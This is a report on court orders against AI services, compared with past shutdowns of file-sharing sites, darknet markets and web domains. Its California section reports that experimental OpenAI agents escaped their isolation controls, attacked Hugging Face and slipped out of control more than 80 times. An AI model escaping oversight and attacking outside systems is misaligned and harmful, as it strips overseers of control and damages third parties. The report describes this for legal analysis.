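The request to keep minors off ChatGPT fits the original claims much better, but it would affect adults too. Florida points out that a child can register with a false date of birth and that ChatGPT answers people who have no account. An effective ban would therefore require OpenAI to check the age of every user in Florida and turn away anonymous visitors there. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar burden on adults in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. OpenAI could argue that this precedent doesn't extend to ChatGPT, because most of what ChatGPT writes is lawful for children to read.

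The other requests vary in how easily a court could enforce them. Anyone can check whether a chatbot still uses the word "I", but it is much harder to tell whether a follow-up question is meant to help the user or to keep the user talking. OpenAI and the state could argue about individual conversations for years.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the motion (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for emergency order to halt ChatGPT development*). Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation lists the motion as under deliberation (*Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026).

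### California's suit over OpenAI's testing

On 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, largely over its internal training and testing rather than ChatGPT. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The company builds safeguards into the models it releases but removes or omits them during training and experiments. According to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later.

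About 700 agents took part in that attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and information that was already public.

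The suit makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can rely on OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about its safety precautions. The second, a nuisance claim, is that the testing endangers everyone who uses an internet-connected computer. This claim avoids the problem of control that defeated Oklahoma's opioid case, because OpenAI controlled the experimental models throughout, or at least was supposed to.

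California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the judge instead counted every Californian whom the company had misled. Either way, the order to change its practices would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

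Closing ChatGPT would do almost nothing about the harm that California describes, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. To address that harm, an order would have to restrict testing, for instance by keeping experimental models off the internet or requiring staff to watch them at all times. A judge could check such conditions more easily than limits on what a chatbot may say, because an inspector can see whether a test machine has an internet connection. If OpenAI broke the conditions, the judge could order it to stop all testing. Customers would keep the models they already had, but OpenAI would struggle to release new ones.

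On 26 August, almost three months before the suit, OpenAI gave its own account of the attack. It acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised part of its own research infrastructure. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected customer data or the availability of its services. Those changes could become its best defence against an injunction, because injunctions exist to prevent future harm rather than punish past conduct. California has tried to pre-empt that argument by citing similar attacks that came to light after the one on Hugging Face.

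California has framed its request as a demand for safer development. The attorney general's office accepts that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth if companies build it safely, so the state is unlikely to seek OpenAI's closure.

### The Dutch ban on Grok's undressing images

An Amsterdam court granted an order against Grok on 26 March 2026, but neither American suit has led to one so far. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, brought the case in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent disputes. The court banned Grok from making images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

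xAI argued that it had already added restrictions and could not guarantee that no user would get around them. Offlimits answered by showing that, shortly before the hearing, it had still managed to make a nude video of a person with Grok. The judge therefore had direct evidence that the company's own measures did not work, which is exactly what a claimant needs in order to get past a defendant's promise to do better.

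The judge also barred the social network X from offering Grok for as long as the breach continued. If the company doesn't comply with the ban on one function, the order comes close to shutting down the whole service, including its many lawful uses. This also makes up for the cap on the penalty, because X's duty to withdraw Grok continues after the fines reach their limit.

Offlimits says that the ban binds the companies worldwide because it protects people living in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. A user in Brazil who undresses a photograph of a woman living in Utrecht harms someone the ban protects, so switching the feature off only for Dutch internet addresses would not be enough. Grok usually can't tell from a photograph where a person lives, so the only safe way to comply is to refuse such requests everywhere. If that reading is right, a national court can change a function worldwide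 without claiming any power over users abroad.

The order is easier to enforce abroad against X than against xAI. X runs its European business through an Irish company, and EU rules make a Dutch judgment enforceable in Ireland without a new trial. xAI is an American company, and a US court would not automatically collect a Dutch penalty from it. The order that X withdraw Grok is therefore particularly useful. If Offlimits believes the companies have broken the ban, it can have a bailiff claim the penalty, and the companies can then dispute the breach before a judge.

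Minnesota banned AI nudification by statute, and xAI sued to block the law. A federal judge refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July 2026, the day before the law took effect, and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The law therefore stays in force while the suit continues. It applies to every company at once, whereas Offlimits would have to bring a separate case over each new chatbot.

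### Closing the nudify sites

Nudify sites are the clearest case for a whole-service order, because a site that exists only to make fake nude images of people without their consent has almost no lawful use for a court to protect. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular ones, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which the state later used against OpenAI, and argued that the sites broke laws against deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. He asked the court to shut them down permanently.

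By mid-2025, ten of the 16 sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. One operator, Briver, had settled, agreeing to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. Ten out of 16 is a fairly good result, but the suit achieved less than that count suggests. A site that only blocks Californian visitors still works in Nevada, and for anyone in California with a VPN. It is also unclear from the count how many users moved to other nudify sites, and new ones are cheap to start.

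Chiu could settle with Briver because he knew who it was. He had to sue other operators under placeholder names, which US procedure allows when a claimant doesn't yet know a defendant's identity. A court can enter judgment against an operator who never appears, but that operator won't obey it, so the judgment is useful mainly against the companies that host the site, register its domain name or process its payments.

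In October 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, acting without a court, ordered the operator of the nudify service Clothoff, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Like an injunction, the order works only if the company complies, and the company has little to lose in Italy by ignoring it.

### Orders about one account, one website or one name

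Several courts have made much narrower orders. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. He had recently left a mental-health facility, and she feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats. OpenAI had already suspended his account. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

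That order placed almost no burden on OpenAI and affected no other customer. But it gave little protection, because locking an account doesn't by itself stop someone from opening another or using ChatGPT without one, and he could still use another company's chatbot.

A trademark order was narrower still. In February 2026 Judge Eumi Lee barred OpenAI from calling features of its video generator Sora "cameo", or anything confusingly similar, while a suit by the personalised-video company Cameo continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could comply by renaming the features without changing them or the model.

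Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. The suit relied on federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that kept the agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She thought Amazon was likely to win because Comet's users had given their permission but Amazon had not. The Ninth Circuit temporarily suspended the injunction about a week later. The injunction would have stopped the agent from shopping on Amazon, an important function for a shopping agent, but left Comet working on every other website.

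GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a ruling against OpenAI that could be much harder to obey. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and reproduced them when users asked. The court found that the answers and the copies stored in the models' weights infringed copyright, and it ordered OpenAI to stop both kinds of infringement. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

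A filter can stop a chatbot from reciting a song, but it doesn't remove the song from the weights. If the ruling stands, OpenAI might have to retrain the affected models, license the lyrics or stop running those models in Germany. A licence would cost the least, and GEMA wanted one from the start. An order about nine songs could therefore grow into an order about a whole model, although in *Getty v. Stability AI* the same month, an English judge took a different view of what weights contain.

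### Who can be reached, and what for

Courts can most easily enforce orders against companies such as OpenAI, X and Perplexity, which have offices, lawyers and assets and turn up in court. But these companies also have very large numbers of lawful users, which pushes judges towards ordering changes to a single function rather than closing the service. A judge would hardly hesitate to close a nudify site, but the order may be hard to enforce because the operator may be anonymous or abroad.

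The cases against nudify sites are a poor guide to what would happen if a court ordered OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT, because a large company would probably comply while it appealed, and the main dispute would be over the harm to its customers. The narrow orders against large companies are likewise little help in predicting how courts would treat a small, anonymous service that sells a dangerous model.

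The Amsterdam order's combination of the two remedies suits a function that a court can test, such as undressing people in photographs. It would work badly for Florida's demand that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's reliability, because the whole service would depend on the outcome of each dispute.

Regulators or ministries have generally issued the official orders that took large AI services offline. Italy's data-protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there in 2023, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US regulators have also obtained orders to delete models, usually in settlements.

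## What happened when courts closed file-sharing services?

The orders against AI companies are too few and too recent to show what a shutdown does. File-sharing services are a better guide because judges, or police acting on warrants, closed several very large ones between 2001 and 2012, and researchers measured some of the effects. Almost every targeted company stopped operating, but copying often continued, especially where the network didn't run on the company's own machines or users could easily find a substitute.

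### Napster and its central index

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) describes how it worked. A user installed a free program and put music files in a folder, and the program sent the names of those files to Napster. Napster's servers combined the names into one index, which listed only the files of people who were online. When someone searched for a song, the server checked the index for matching file names and sent back the address of a computer that had one. The two computers then connected directly, so the songs never passed through Napster's servers. Users had no way to find each other's music without the index.

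In July 2000 Judge Marilyn Patel ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the record companies' music without permission. The companies had to post $5 million as security, although Napster valued itself at $1.5 to $2 billion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it heard the appeal. In February 2001 the court agreed that an injunction was necessary but found this one too broad. Up to 87% of the files on Napster may have been copyrighted, but the court held that a judge could not issue an injunction against a network merely because people could use it to infringe copyright. The record companies therefore had to tell Napster which works to block and give examples of the file names, and Napster had to search its index for those works and remove them.

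Napster's first filter looked for those names, but users chose their own file names, so a misspelt artist or title could slip through. After three months of reports and hearings, Patel, assisted by a technical adviser, found that Napster still wasn't complying properly. Napster switched off file transfers while it installed and tested a second filter, which used audio fingerprinting to recognise a recording by its sound. In July 2001 Patel ordered it to keep transfers off until it could show that the filter worked, saying the aim was "to get it down to zero".

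Napster appealed again, arguing that zero tolerance was a new and impossible standard. Beezer (2002) wrote the opinion upholding the shutdown in *A&M Records v. Napster*. He explained that the standard applied only to works the record companies had listed, and that it required Napster to do everything feasible to block them. He also held that Patel could demand a better filter once the first had failed. By then Napster's free service had been off for months. It never came back, and the company went bankrupt in 2002.

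The Ninth Circuit rejected the broad order against Napster, but the service closed anyway because it couldn't comply with the narrower one. An AI company could face the same problem. Chatbot filters don't catch everything, so a judge who required almost no infringing output could keep a chatbot offline indefinitely without ordering a permanent closure.

### Grokster and StreamCast, which had no index to switch off

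Seltzer recounts in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* that programmers responded to the Napster injunction by quickly building networks without a central directory. Grokster's program used a system called FastTrack, which turned some users' more powerful computers into temporary indexes for the others. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, used a network called Gnutella, in which each computer passed searches on to the computers connected to it. Neither company's servers handled the searches or the files.

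StreamCast prepared for Napster's closure by giving away a Napster-compatible program and using the resulting network to promote Morpheus. One executive wrote that StreamCast would be "positioned to capture the flood of their 32 million users", according to the Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005).

The lower courts had found Grokster and StreamCast not liable for their users' copying, partly because the companies couldn't see which files people copied. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result, holding that a company that distributes a product and actively promotes its use for infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the product has. The evidence included the companies' pursuit of Napster's users, their failure to attempt any filtering, and advertising income that grew with use. Grokster shut down that November.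 Kazaa, another FastTrack service, agreed in July 2006 to pay the music industry in a settlement (InternetNews, *StreamCast Up Streaming Creek*).

StreamCast kept fighting the case and lost in September 2006. The record companies and film studios then asked for an order that would have kept Morpheus off the market until it could "exhaustively" prevent infringement. Wilson (2007) refused in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, because no filter was perfect and the order would have amounted to a ban on a product with lawful uses. The judge also doubted that a shutdown would do much good. He had found in 2003 that if StreamCast switched off every computer it controlled, its users could go on sharing files with little or no interruption.

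The judge instead ordered StreamCast to build the most effective filter it could into future versions and to push existing users to upgrade. StreamCast had released a filtered version in November 2006 and prompted people running older ones to upgrade, but according to its own figures, only about a third of download sessions in December and January came from filtered copies. It said the filter blocked 92.5% of copyrighted audio and video files, although the claimants could still download every song in the Top 40 that December. Even if the 92.5% figure was right, the filter would have stopped less than a third of infringing downloads across all versions, assuming that people with old and new copies wanted much the same files.

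StreamCast told Wilson that it could not force anyone to upgrade, and Kazaa's owner had the same problem. Another service, iMesh, reported that at most a few thousand people still used its old program. Its upgrade campaign may have worked, but some of its users had probably moved to an unfiltered rival.

Wilson's order was never fully tested, because StreamCast filed for bankruptcy in April 2008 while a court-appointed expert was still comparing filters. Thousands of people could still use their old copies of Morpheus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morpheus throws in the towel* (2008). Closing the company had removed the only party the court could order to send them an upgrade.

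### LimeWire and its remote settings

LimeWire, the most popular file-sharing program of the late 2000s, also ran on Gnutella. It searched other users' computers directly (Levi, 2010, *Arista Records v. Lime Group Summary*). People had downloaded it an estimated 200 million times. Judge Kimba Wood found the company liable in May 2010, and on 26 October she signed a permanent injunction that both sides had accepted.

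The order required LimeWire to disable searching, downloading, uploading and file trading in its software (InformationWeek, *LimeWire Ordered To Shut Down*). It expressly covered copies people had already installed. The company also had to give users a tool to remove the program and get the record companies' permission before releasing a new version, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010).

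The company behind LimeWire could affect installed copies because the program took some of its settings from the company. An anonymous source said that the remaining developers shut down the company's servers and changed those settings on the day of the order, and then lost their jobs (Complete Music Update's *Unofficial new version of LimeWire appears online*).

Within weeks of the shutdown, anonymous programmers released LimeWire Pirate Edition. It didn't need the company's servers and ignored remote settings, so the company could remotely control only the official program. It also included features that had previously cost money. LimeWire itself obtained a court order against the website that offered the pirate edition, but copies kept circulating on torrent networks, according to MTLR's *LimeWire Pirates* (2010).

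Even so, fewer people shared music afterwards. The market research firm NPD surveyed 5,549 Americans in January 2011 and found that 9% of US internet users had downloaded music through file-sharing networks in the last quarter of 2010, down from 12% in the previous quarter (*Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure*). LimeWire was still available for most of October, and its share of those downloaders fell from 56% to 32%. FrostWire, a similar program, rose from 10% to 21%, and uTorrent from 8% to 12%, according to MacTech's *With LimeWire shuttered, peer-to-peer music sharing declines* (2011).

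FrostWire's share of file-sharers doubled partly because there were fewer of them. Its share of all internet users rose only from roughly 1.2% to 1.9%, while file-sharing as a whole lost three percentage points. Many LimeWire users therefore seem to have stopped sharing files, at least for a few months.

The survey has no comparison group, so it can't separate the closure's effect from the effects of other changes that autumn. NPD's publicity compared the 9% with a peak of 16% in late 2007, and SiliconANGLE (2011) objected that this didn't show how much of the fall came before the closure. The 12% figure partly resolves this, since file-sharing fell from 16% to 12% in the nearly three years before the injunction, then to 9% in the single quarter when LimeWire closed. But people were reporting their own illegal downloads from memory, and the survey did not count those who had moved from file-sharing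 networks to download sites or streaming.

In *LimeWire goes down, but where do its users go?* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), Jon Healey argued that the record companies had wasted an opportunity. LimeWire had nearly finished a service for licensed music, but the companies wouldn't grant the licenses until it had settled their damages claims. Healey thought that offering users a lawful replacement on the day of the shutdown would have reduced infringement more in the long run than telling them to go elsewhere.

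### Megaupload and the files people lost

Megaupload stored users' files centrally. A user uploaded a file and received a link, and anyone with the link could download it. Other websites collected links to films and music. Megaupload claimed 150 million registered users, some of whom used it only to back up or send their own files.

On 19 January 2012 US prosecutors charged Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing service Megaupload, and several colleagues with criminal copyright infringement. The authorities seized Megaupload's domain names, froze its money and searched its rented servers under warrants, while police in New Zealand arrested Dotcom at his home. The service went offline within hours, and Megaupload had no chance to contest the closure beforehand. More than ten years later, Dotcom had still not been extradited to face the criminal charges.

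Two groups of economists used the sudden closure of Megaupload as an experiment and reached different conclusions. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, studied digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries, using figures from three major studios. They measured Megaupload's popularity by the share of each country's internet users who had visited it in December 2011. Revenue rose most in the countries where Megaupload had been most popular, as would be expected if the closure led people to pay. They estimated that the closure raised the three studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%.

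That comparison is better than a before-and-after count, because a general rise in online film sales would have shown up in every country. But it covers only 12 countries, and it assumes that sales in countries with heavy and light Megaupload use would otherwise have followed the same path. Danaher and Smith did not measure piracy, so they can't say how many people switched to another illegal site. They also did not look at cinemas or DVDs, which brought in far more money than downloads in 2012.

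In *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (2017), Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer compared weekly box-office revenue in many countries in 2011 and 2012 for films that had been available on Megaupload and films that had not. Only films that opened in a large number of cinemas gained from Megaupload's closure. The average effect on revenue was negative, although in an earlier version, *Piracy and Movie Revenues* (2013), it was too small to distinguish from zero.

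The authors suggest that people who watch a film illegally also talk about it, and that small films without large advertising budgets depend on word of mouth. The evidence for this is indirect. People don't upload films at random, so the films on Megaupload probably differed from the others in ways that also affected ticket sales. The closure could also have changed sales of the comparison films, for instance if someone who could no longer watch one film at home went out to see another.

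The two findings can both be true, since a person who used to watch pirated films at home is more likely to rent one online than to buy a cinema ticket. Even the larger estimate is modest, given that Megaupload was one of the world's biggest piracy sites. It suggests that most of the site's users either found the films elsewhere without paying or did without them.

Neither study measured the loss to people who had stored their own files on Megaupload. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio for a living, kept copies of his videos there, and his own hard drive had failed shortly before the closure. With help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, he asked the federal court in Virginia to return his files. The prosecutors replied that they had copied the evidence they needed and no longer controlled the servers, and that Goodwin could pursue the hosting company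 or Megaupload. But Megaupload's money was frozen, so it couldn't pay the hosting company, which said that storing the machines cost it thousands of dollars a day. Goodwin was still asking for his videos years later. Another host, LeaseWeb in the Netherlands, kept 630 Megaupload servers for about a year without payment and then wiped them.

Nobody knows how many lawful files disappeared. Tobias Lauinger and colleagues at Northeastern University examined a sample of Megaupload's files. They judged about 31% to be probably infringing and at least 4% to be clearly legitimate, and couldn't classify the rest. Megaupload had hundreds of millions of uploads, so 4% is more than ten million files. A warrant that let users retrieve their own files for a month would have prevented much of this harm, though somebody would have had to pay for the servers and block access to the pirated films.

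### How quickly kino.to's users moved

Kino.to, the streaming site in the Austrian blocking case, was the most popular of its kind in Germany. It mainly linked to films stored elsewhere. In June 2011 police raided its operators in several European countries, arrested more than a dozen people and took the site offline.

Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert studied the closure of kino.to in *Catch Me If You Can*, using the web browsing records of about 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries. The other countries served as the comparison group, since the raid should have had little effect there. The closure did little to reduce illegal viewing or increase lawful viewing, mainly because users soon switched to other unlicensed sites. In a 2015 version of the study, they estimated that kino.to's users cut their visits to piracy sites by 30% in the first four weeks, while their visits to licensed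 film sites rose by only 2.5%.

This is the best evidence here on displacement, the share of users who move to a substitute after a shutdown, because the authors could follow the same people from one site to the next. They also found that the audience was spread over more sites afterwards. The police had closed the market leader with one raid, but would now have needed several to reach as many viewers.

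The records show which sites people visited but not which films they watched. German viewers also had few legal streaming services in 2011 (Netflix arrived there in 2014), so a similar raid today might send more people to paid sites. The study also can't show whether the arrests discouraged others from starting piracy sites, which was presumably part of their purpose.

### Why some operators were easier to close

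The time it took to get an order varied widely. The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and its file transfers stopped 19 months later. LimeWire lasted more than four years after it was sued, and StreamCast lasted six years before Wilson ordered it to filter. Napster's index helped the claimants in court as well as afterwards, because it proved that the company could find and block the infringing files. StreamCast had no such index, which was a successful defence for several years. Megaupload and kino.to closed fastest because the police used criminal warrants and didn't have to sue first.

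Once a court acted, established companies were easier to control than anonymous operators, as in the AI cases. LimeWire agreed to the terms of its own closure and then went to court against the people who had copied its program. The anonymous programmers behind Pirate Edition had no business to protect and didn't need to keep a server running. A court order could take down their website but not the copies other people were already sharing.

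Closing a service easily did not guarantee a large drop in copying. Kino.to was easy to close, but its users could immediately go elsewhere. LimeWire's network was still running when the company closed, yet file-sharing fell sharply in the same quarter, perhaps because many of its users were casual downloaders who didn't look for a replacement. NPD's analyst had expected the most committed users to switch to other services.

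Marlow, the imaginary chatbot, is closer to Napster than to Morpheus as long as only its developer holds the weights. Published weights would be harder to deal with than old copies of Morpheus. A file-sharing program needs other people online with files to share, so it becomes less useful as they leave, but a downloaded model works just as well if everyone else has stopped using it.

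## What happened when police seized darknet markets and website domains?

Police have closed most of the leading darknet markets of roughly the past decade, but buyers and sellers were usually trading elsewhere within days or weeks. Seizing only the web address of an ordinary site tends to have even less effect, because an operator who still has the server can buy a new address for a few dollars. Most of the exceptions involved many sites closing at once or customers losing trust in the remaining sites.

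### What a market seizure takes

A darknet market is a website where independent sellers offer mostly illegal goods, especially drugs. People can reach it only through special software, usually Tor, which passes each connection through several computers so that neither the visitor nor the site can easily locate the other. Buyers pay in Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency. The market often holds the payment until the parcel arrives, then pays the seller and keeps a commission. Buyers also rate sellers, and good ratings matter a lot to sellers because they cannot use their real names.

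Police who find a darknet market's servers can shut the market down, take the cryptocurrency held there and read the order records and messages. They can also arrest the operators if they identify them. But the sellers hold the drugs, and sellers and buyers can still trade elsewhere unless police identify them from the records.

Tor derives a darknet address from a cryptographic key that the operator holds. No company registers these addresses, so to seize one, police have to find the server or the person with the key.

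### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Silk Road, the first modern darknet market, opened in 2011. The FBI estimated its total sales at about $200 million. On 2 October 2013 US authorities closed it, arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht, and seized more than $33 million in bitcoin. Ulbricht received a life sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

In the six weeks after the closure, the number of sellers doubled on a rival market called Black Market Reloaded and more than quadrupled on another, Sheep. Sheep's administrator then disappeared with about $100 million of users' money, a common kind of theft known as an exit scam.

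In November 2014, police in the United States and 16 European countries closed several markets at once in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) measured the effects using copies of five markets that an independent researcher had saved between January 2014 and March 2015. Police had closed three of the five, including Silk Road 2, and left Agora and Evolution running. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni estimated sales from the amount of feedback, since buyers usually leave feedback after a purchase.

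Only 6% of the sellers who had worked solely on the closed markets were selling on Agora or Evolution after four weeks, and 8% after 12 weeks. The operation also seems to have scared people on Agora and Evolution, which it left open. Fewer new sellers joined these markets, and a quarter of their existing sellers were inactive four weeks later, although some would have left anyway because seller accounts tend to be short-lived.

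The number of active sellers had almost recovered within a month, and new sellers were joining at the old rate within two. Sales fell for about nine weeks, then rose to roughly twice their earlier level. Prices hardly changed, which suggests that buyers never faced a serious shortage.

The 92% of sellers who did not reappear may not have quit. Some could have moved to a market outside the sample, gone back to selling in person or opened an account under another name. The saved copies were also incomplete, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on broad trends rather than formal statistical tests.

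Researchers can use Bitcoin records to follow people who change their names. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) grouped Bitcoin addresses that seemed to belong to the same user and traced 133 million transactions connected with 31 markets. After the 24 closures they examined, total trade recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. Five days after a closure, 85% of the regular users who would normally have been expected to return were trading on another market. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade.

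The 85% and 8% figures are less contradictory than they look, because ElBahrawy and colleagues counted buyers as well as sellers, and their method would count a seller who changed names but kept the same Bitcoin wallet as having moved. Many of the sellers who vanished after Onymous may therefore have carried on under other names. The 85% also leaves out casual customers. About 38% of all users in the data made only one transaction, and the people who moved had typically traded ten times as much as those who did not.

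The nine-day average is a poor measure of the effect of police action because it pools raids with exit scams and voluntary closures. An exit scam costs users money but gives them no new reason to fear arrest. Operation Onymous, which gave users that reason, had a longer effect.

### The market that police ran themselves

In the summer of 2017 the FBI and the Dutch police tried to use buyers' and sellers' habit of moving to another market when one closed. The FBI took down AlphaBay, then the largest market, in early July without announcing it, so users did not know whether they had lost their money to a scam. Many moved to Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly running after its administrators were arrested in Germany and the police copied its servers. The police switched off the encryption of private messages so they could read buyers' postal addresses. On 20 July, after 27 days in control,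 they closed Hansa and revealed what they had done.

In *Lost in the Dream?*, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) studied where sellers went next by looking at Dream Market, which became the leading market. They searched other markets for the usernames and encryption keys of all 220 sellers who registered on Dream Market's forum in July and August 2017. Half came from AlphaBay alone, 2% from Hansa alone and 8% from both. The other 40% had no traceable history. Of the 131 sellers with a known history, about a third had changed their username, their key or both.

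Van Wegberg and Verburgh think that many of the sellers without a past were experienced sellers who had abandoned their reputations out of fear. The timing is consistent with this, because arrivals with no history kept increasing after police revealed the Hansa operation, while arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off. A few sellers had tried to start afresh but made mistakes that linked them to their old identities, such as reusing an email address, so others probably succeeded. But some of the 40% must have been real newcomers, and nobody has a comparable figure for an earlier closure. The sample also includes only people who kept selling, so it cannot show how many quit.

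A seller who starts again without ratings has to win customers' trust from nothing, which is a real loss even if drug sales continue. Dream Market's forum nevertheless grew from about 10,000 to almost 20,000 users in the first nine months of 2017.

### Archetyp and Operation TorNado

Sellers have since become better at moving their reputations to new markets. In June 2025, police shut down Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users and servers in the Netherlands. Archetyp had encouraged sellers to sign messages with their encryption keys, which proved that a new account belonged to the same person as an old one. According to the Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime, sellers were back on forums within hours, showing these proofs to their customers. Many moved first to two other markets, Abacus and TorZon. Abacus went offline the following month, probably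 in an exit scam.

Police have responded by pursuing the users of closed markets. Between May 2025 and October 2026, police in 14 countries arrested 354 sellers and buyers (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). They were looking for people who had traded on Archetyp and four other markets that were already offline (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*). The operation also covered forums, single-seller shops and encrypted messaging services. One of three sellers targeted in the Czech part had been on Europol's list of high-value targets since 2021 (Šmoldasová, 2026, *Více než 2400 obchodů s drogami na darknetu*).

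The 354 arrests are very few compared with Archetyp's number of users, and an ordinary buyer still runs little risk. The arrests could matter more to large sellers, who can no longer assume that their record disappears with the market. No one has yet measured TorNado's effect on trade.

### How police seize an ordinary domain

Ordinary website names, unlike darknet addresses, depend on companies that a court can reach. Each ending, such as .com, has a registry, which keeps the master list of names under that ending. Registrars are the shops that sell the names to the public. A typical US seizure goes like this:

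1. An investigator gathers evidence, for instance by buying something from the site, and describes it in a sworn statement.
2. A judge who finds probable cause signs a warrant for the name. The owner doesn't take part.
3. Investigators serve the warrant on the registry. For .com and .net this is Verisign, a company in Virginia.
4. The registry changes its entry so that the name points to a government server. Internet directories elsewhere pick up the change over the next few hours, and visitors begin to see a seizure notice.
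5. The government notifies the owner, who can fight in court to get the name back. If nobody does, the government keeps it.

A US court's power to seize a domain depends more on the registry's country than on the owner's or the registrar's. In 2012 US prosecutors seized bodog.com, a gambling site's domain, although a Canadian registrar had sold it, because Verisign, an American company, runs the .com registry. A US judge has no such power over the .ru registry, which is in Russia. Prosecutors would have to ask the Russian authorities for help, or find an American registrar or host that serves the site. Private companies can sometimes get a similar order in a civil case, as Microsoft did against a site involved in reselling stolen access to AI models.

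### Mistaken seizures

The United States used this procedure on a large scale in Operation In Our Sites, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) started in 2010 against piracy and counterfeit goods. By the end of 2013 it had seized well over 2,000 domain names. Most belonged to shops selling counterfeits, whose owners rarely contested the seizures in court. Because a judge hears only the government's side at first, some errors came to light only after a site had been taken down.

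In November 2010 ICE seized the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, over songs it said infringed copyright. The blog's owner said people in the music business had sent him the songs to promote them. The government held the domain for about a year, obtaining secret extensions from the court, and returned it in December 2011 without bringing a case. Court papers released later showed that officials had been waiting for evidence from the recording industry.

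In early 2011 the US government seized the .com and .org names of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to sports broadcasts, although Spanish courts had found the site lawful. Its owner sued to get them back and said traffic had dropped by about a third. A New York judge refused to return the names while the case continued, partly because the company could tell users about its other addresses. That reasoning is awkward for the government, because if users can easily follow a site to a new address, seizing the old one does little to stop it. Prosecutors dropped the case in August 2012, about 19 months after the seizure.

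The largest error came in a parallel operation against child sexual abuse material. In February 2011 the authorities seized mooo.com, a domain that a free service shared among its users, and took down about 84,000 sites unrelated to the investigation. Visitors to people's personal pages saw a notice about child pornography. The government returned the domain within days, but the page owners had no warning and no easy way to explain the notice to their visitors. The harm came from over-blocking, as in the Turkish case about Google Sites, and checking who used the domain would have prevented it.

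### Sci-Hub

Sci-Hub shows that losing a domain name can matter little to a site whose users want to find it. Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, started it in 2011 to give free access to research papers that publishers charge for. It has lost domain names mainly through publishers' civil lawsuits rather than police action.

The publisher Elsevier won a US injunction against Sci-Hub in October 2015, and the site lost its .org address but soon reappeared under .io. In 2017 US courts awarded Elsevier $15 million and the American Chemical Society $4.8 million, but Sci-Hub's founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, paid neither. The society's order also covered internet companies working with Sci-Hub, and within weeks the site lost four more domain names. Its other addresses, including one on Tor, kept working.

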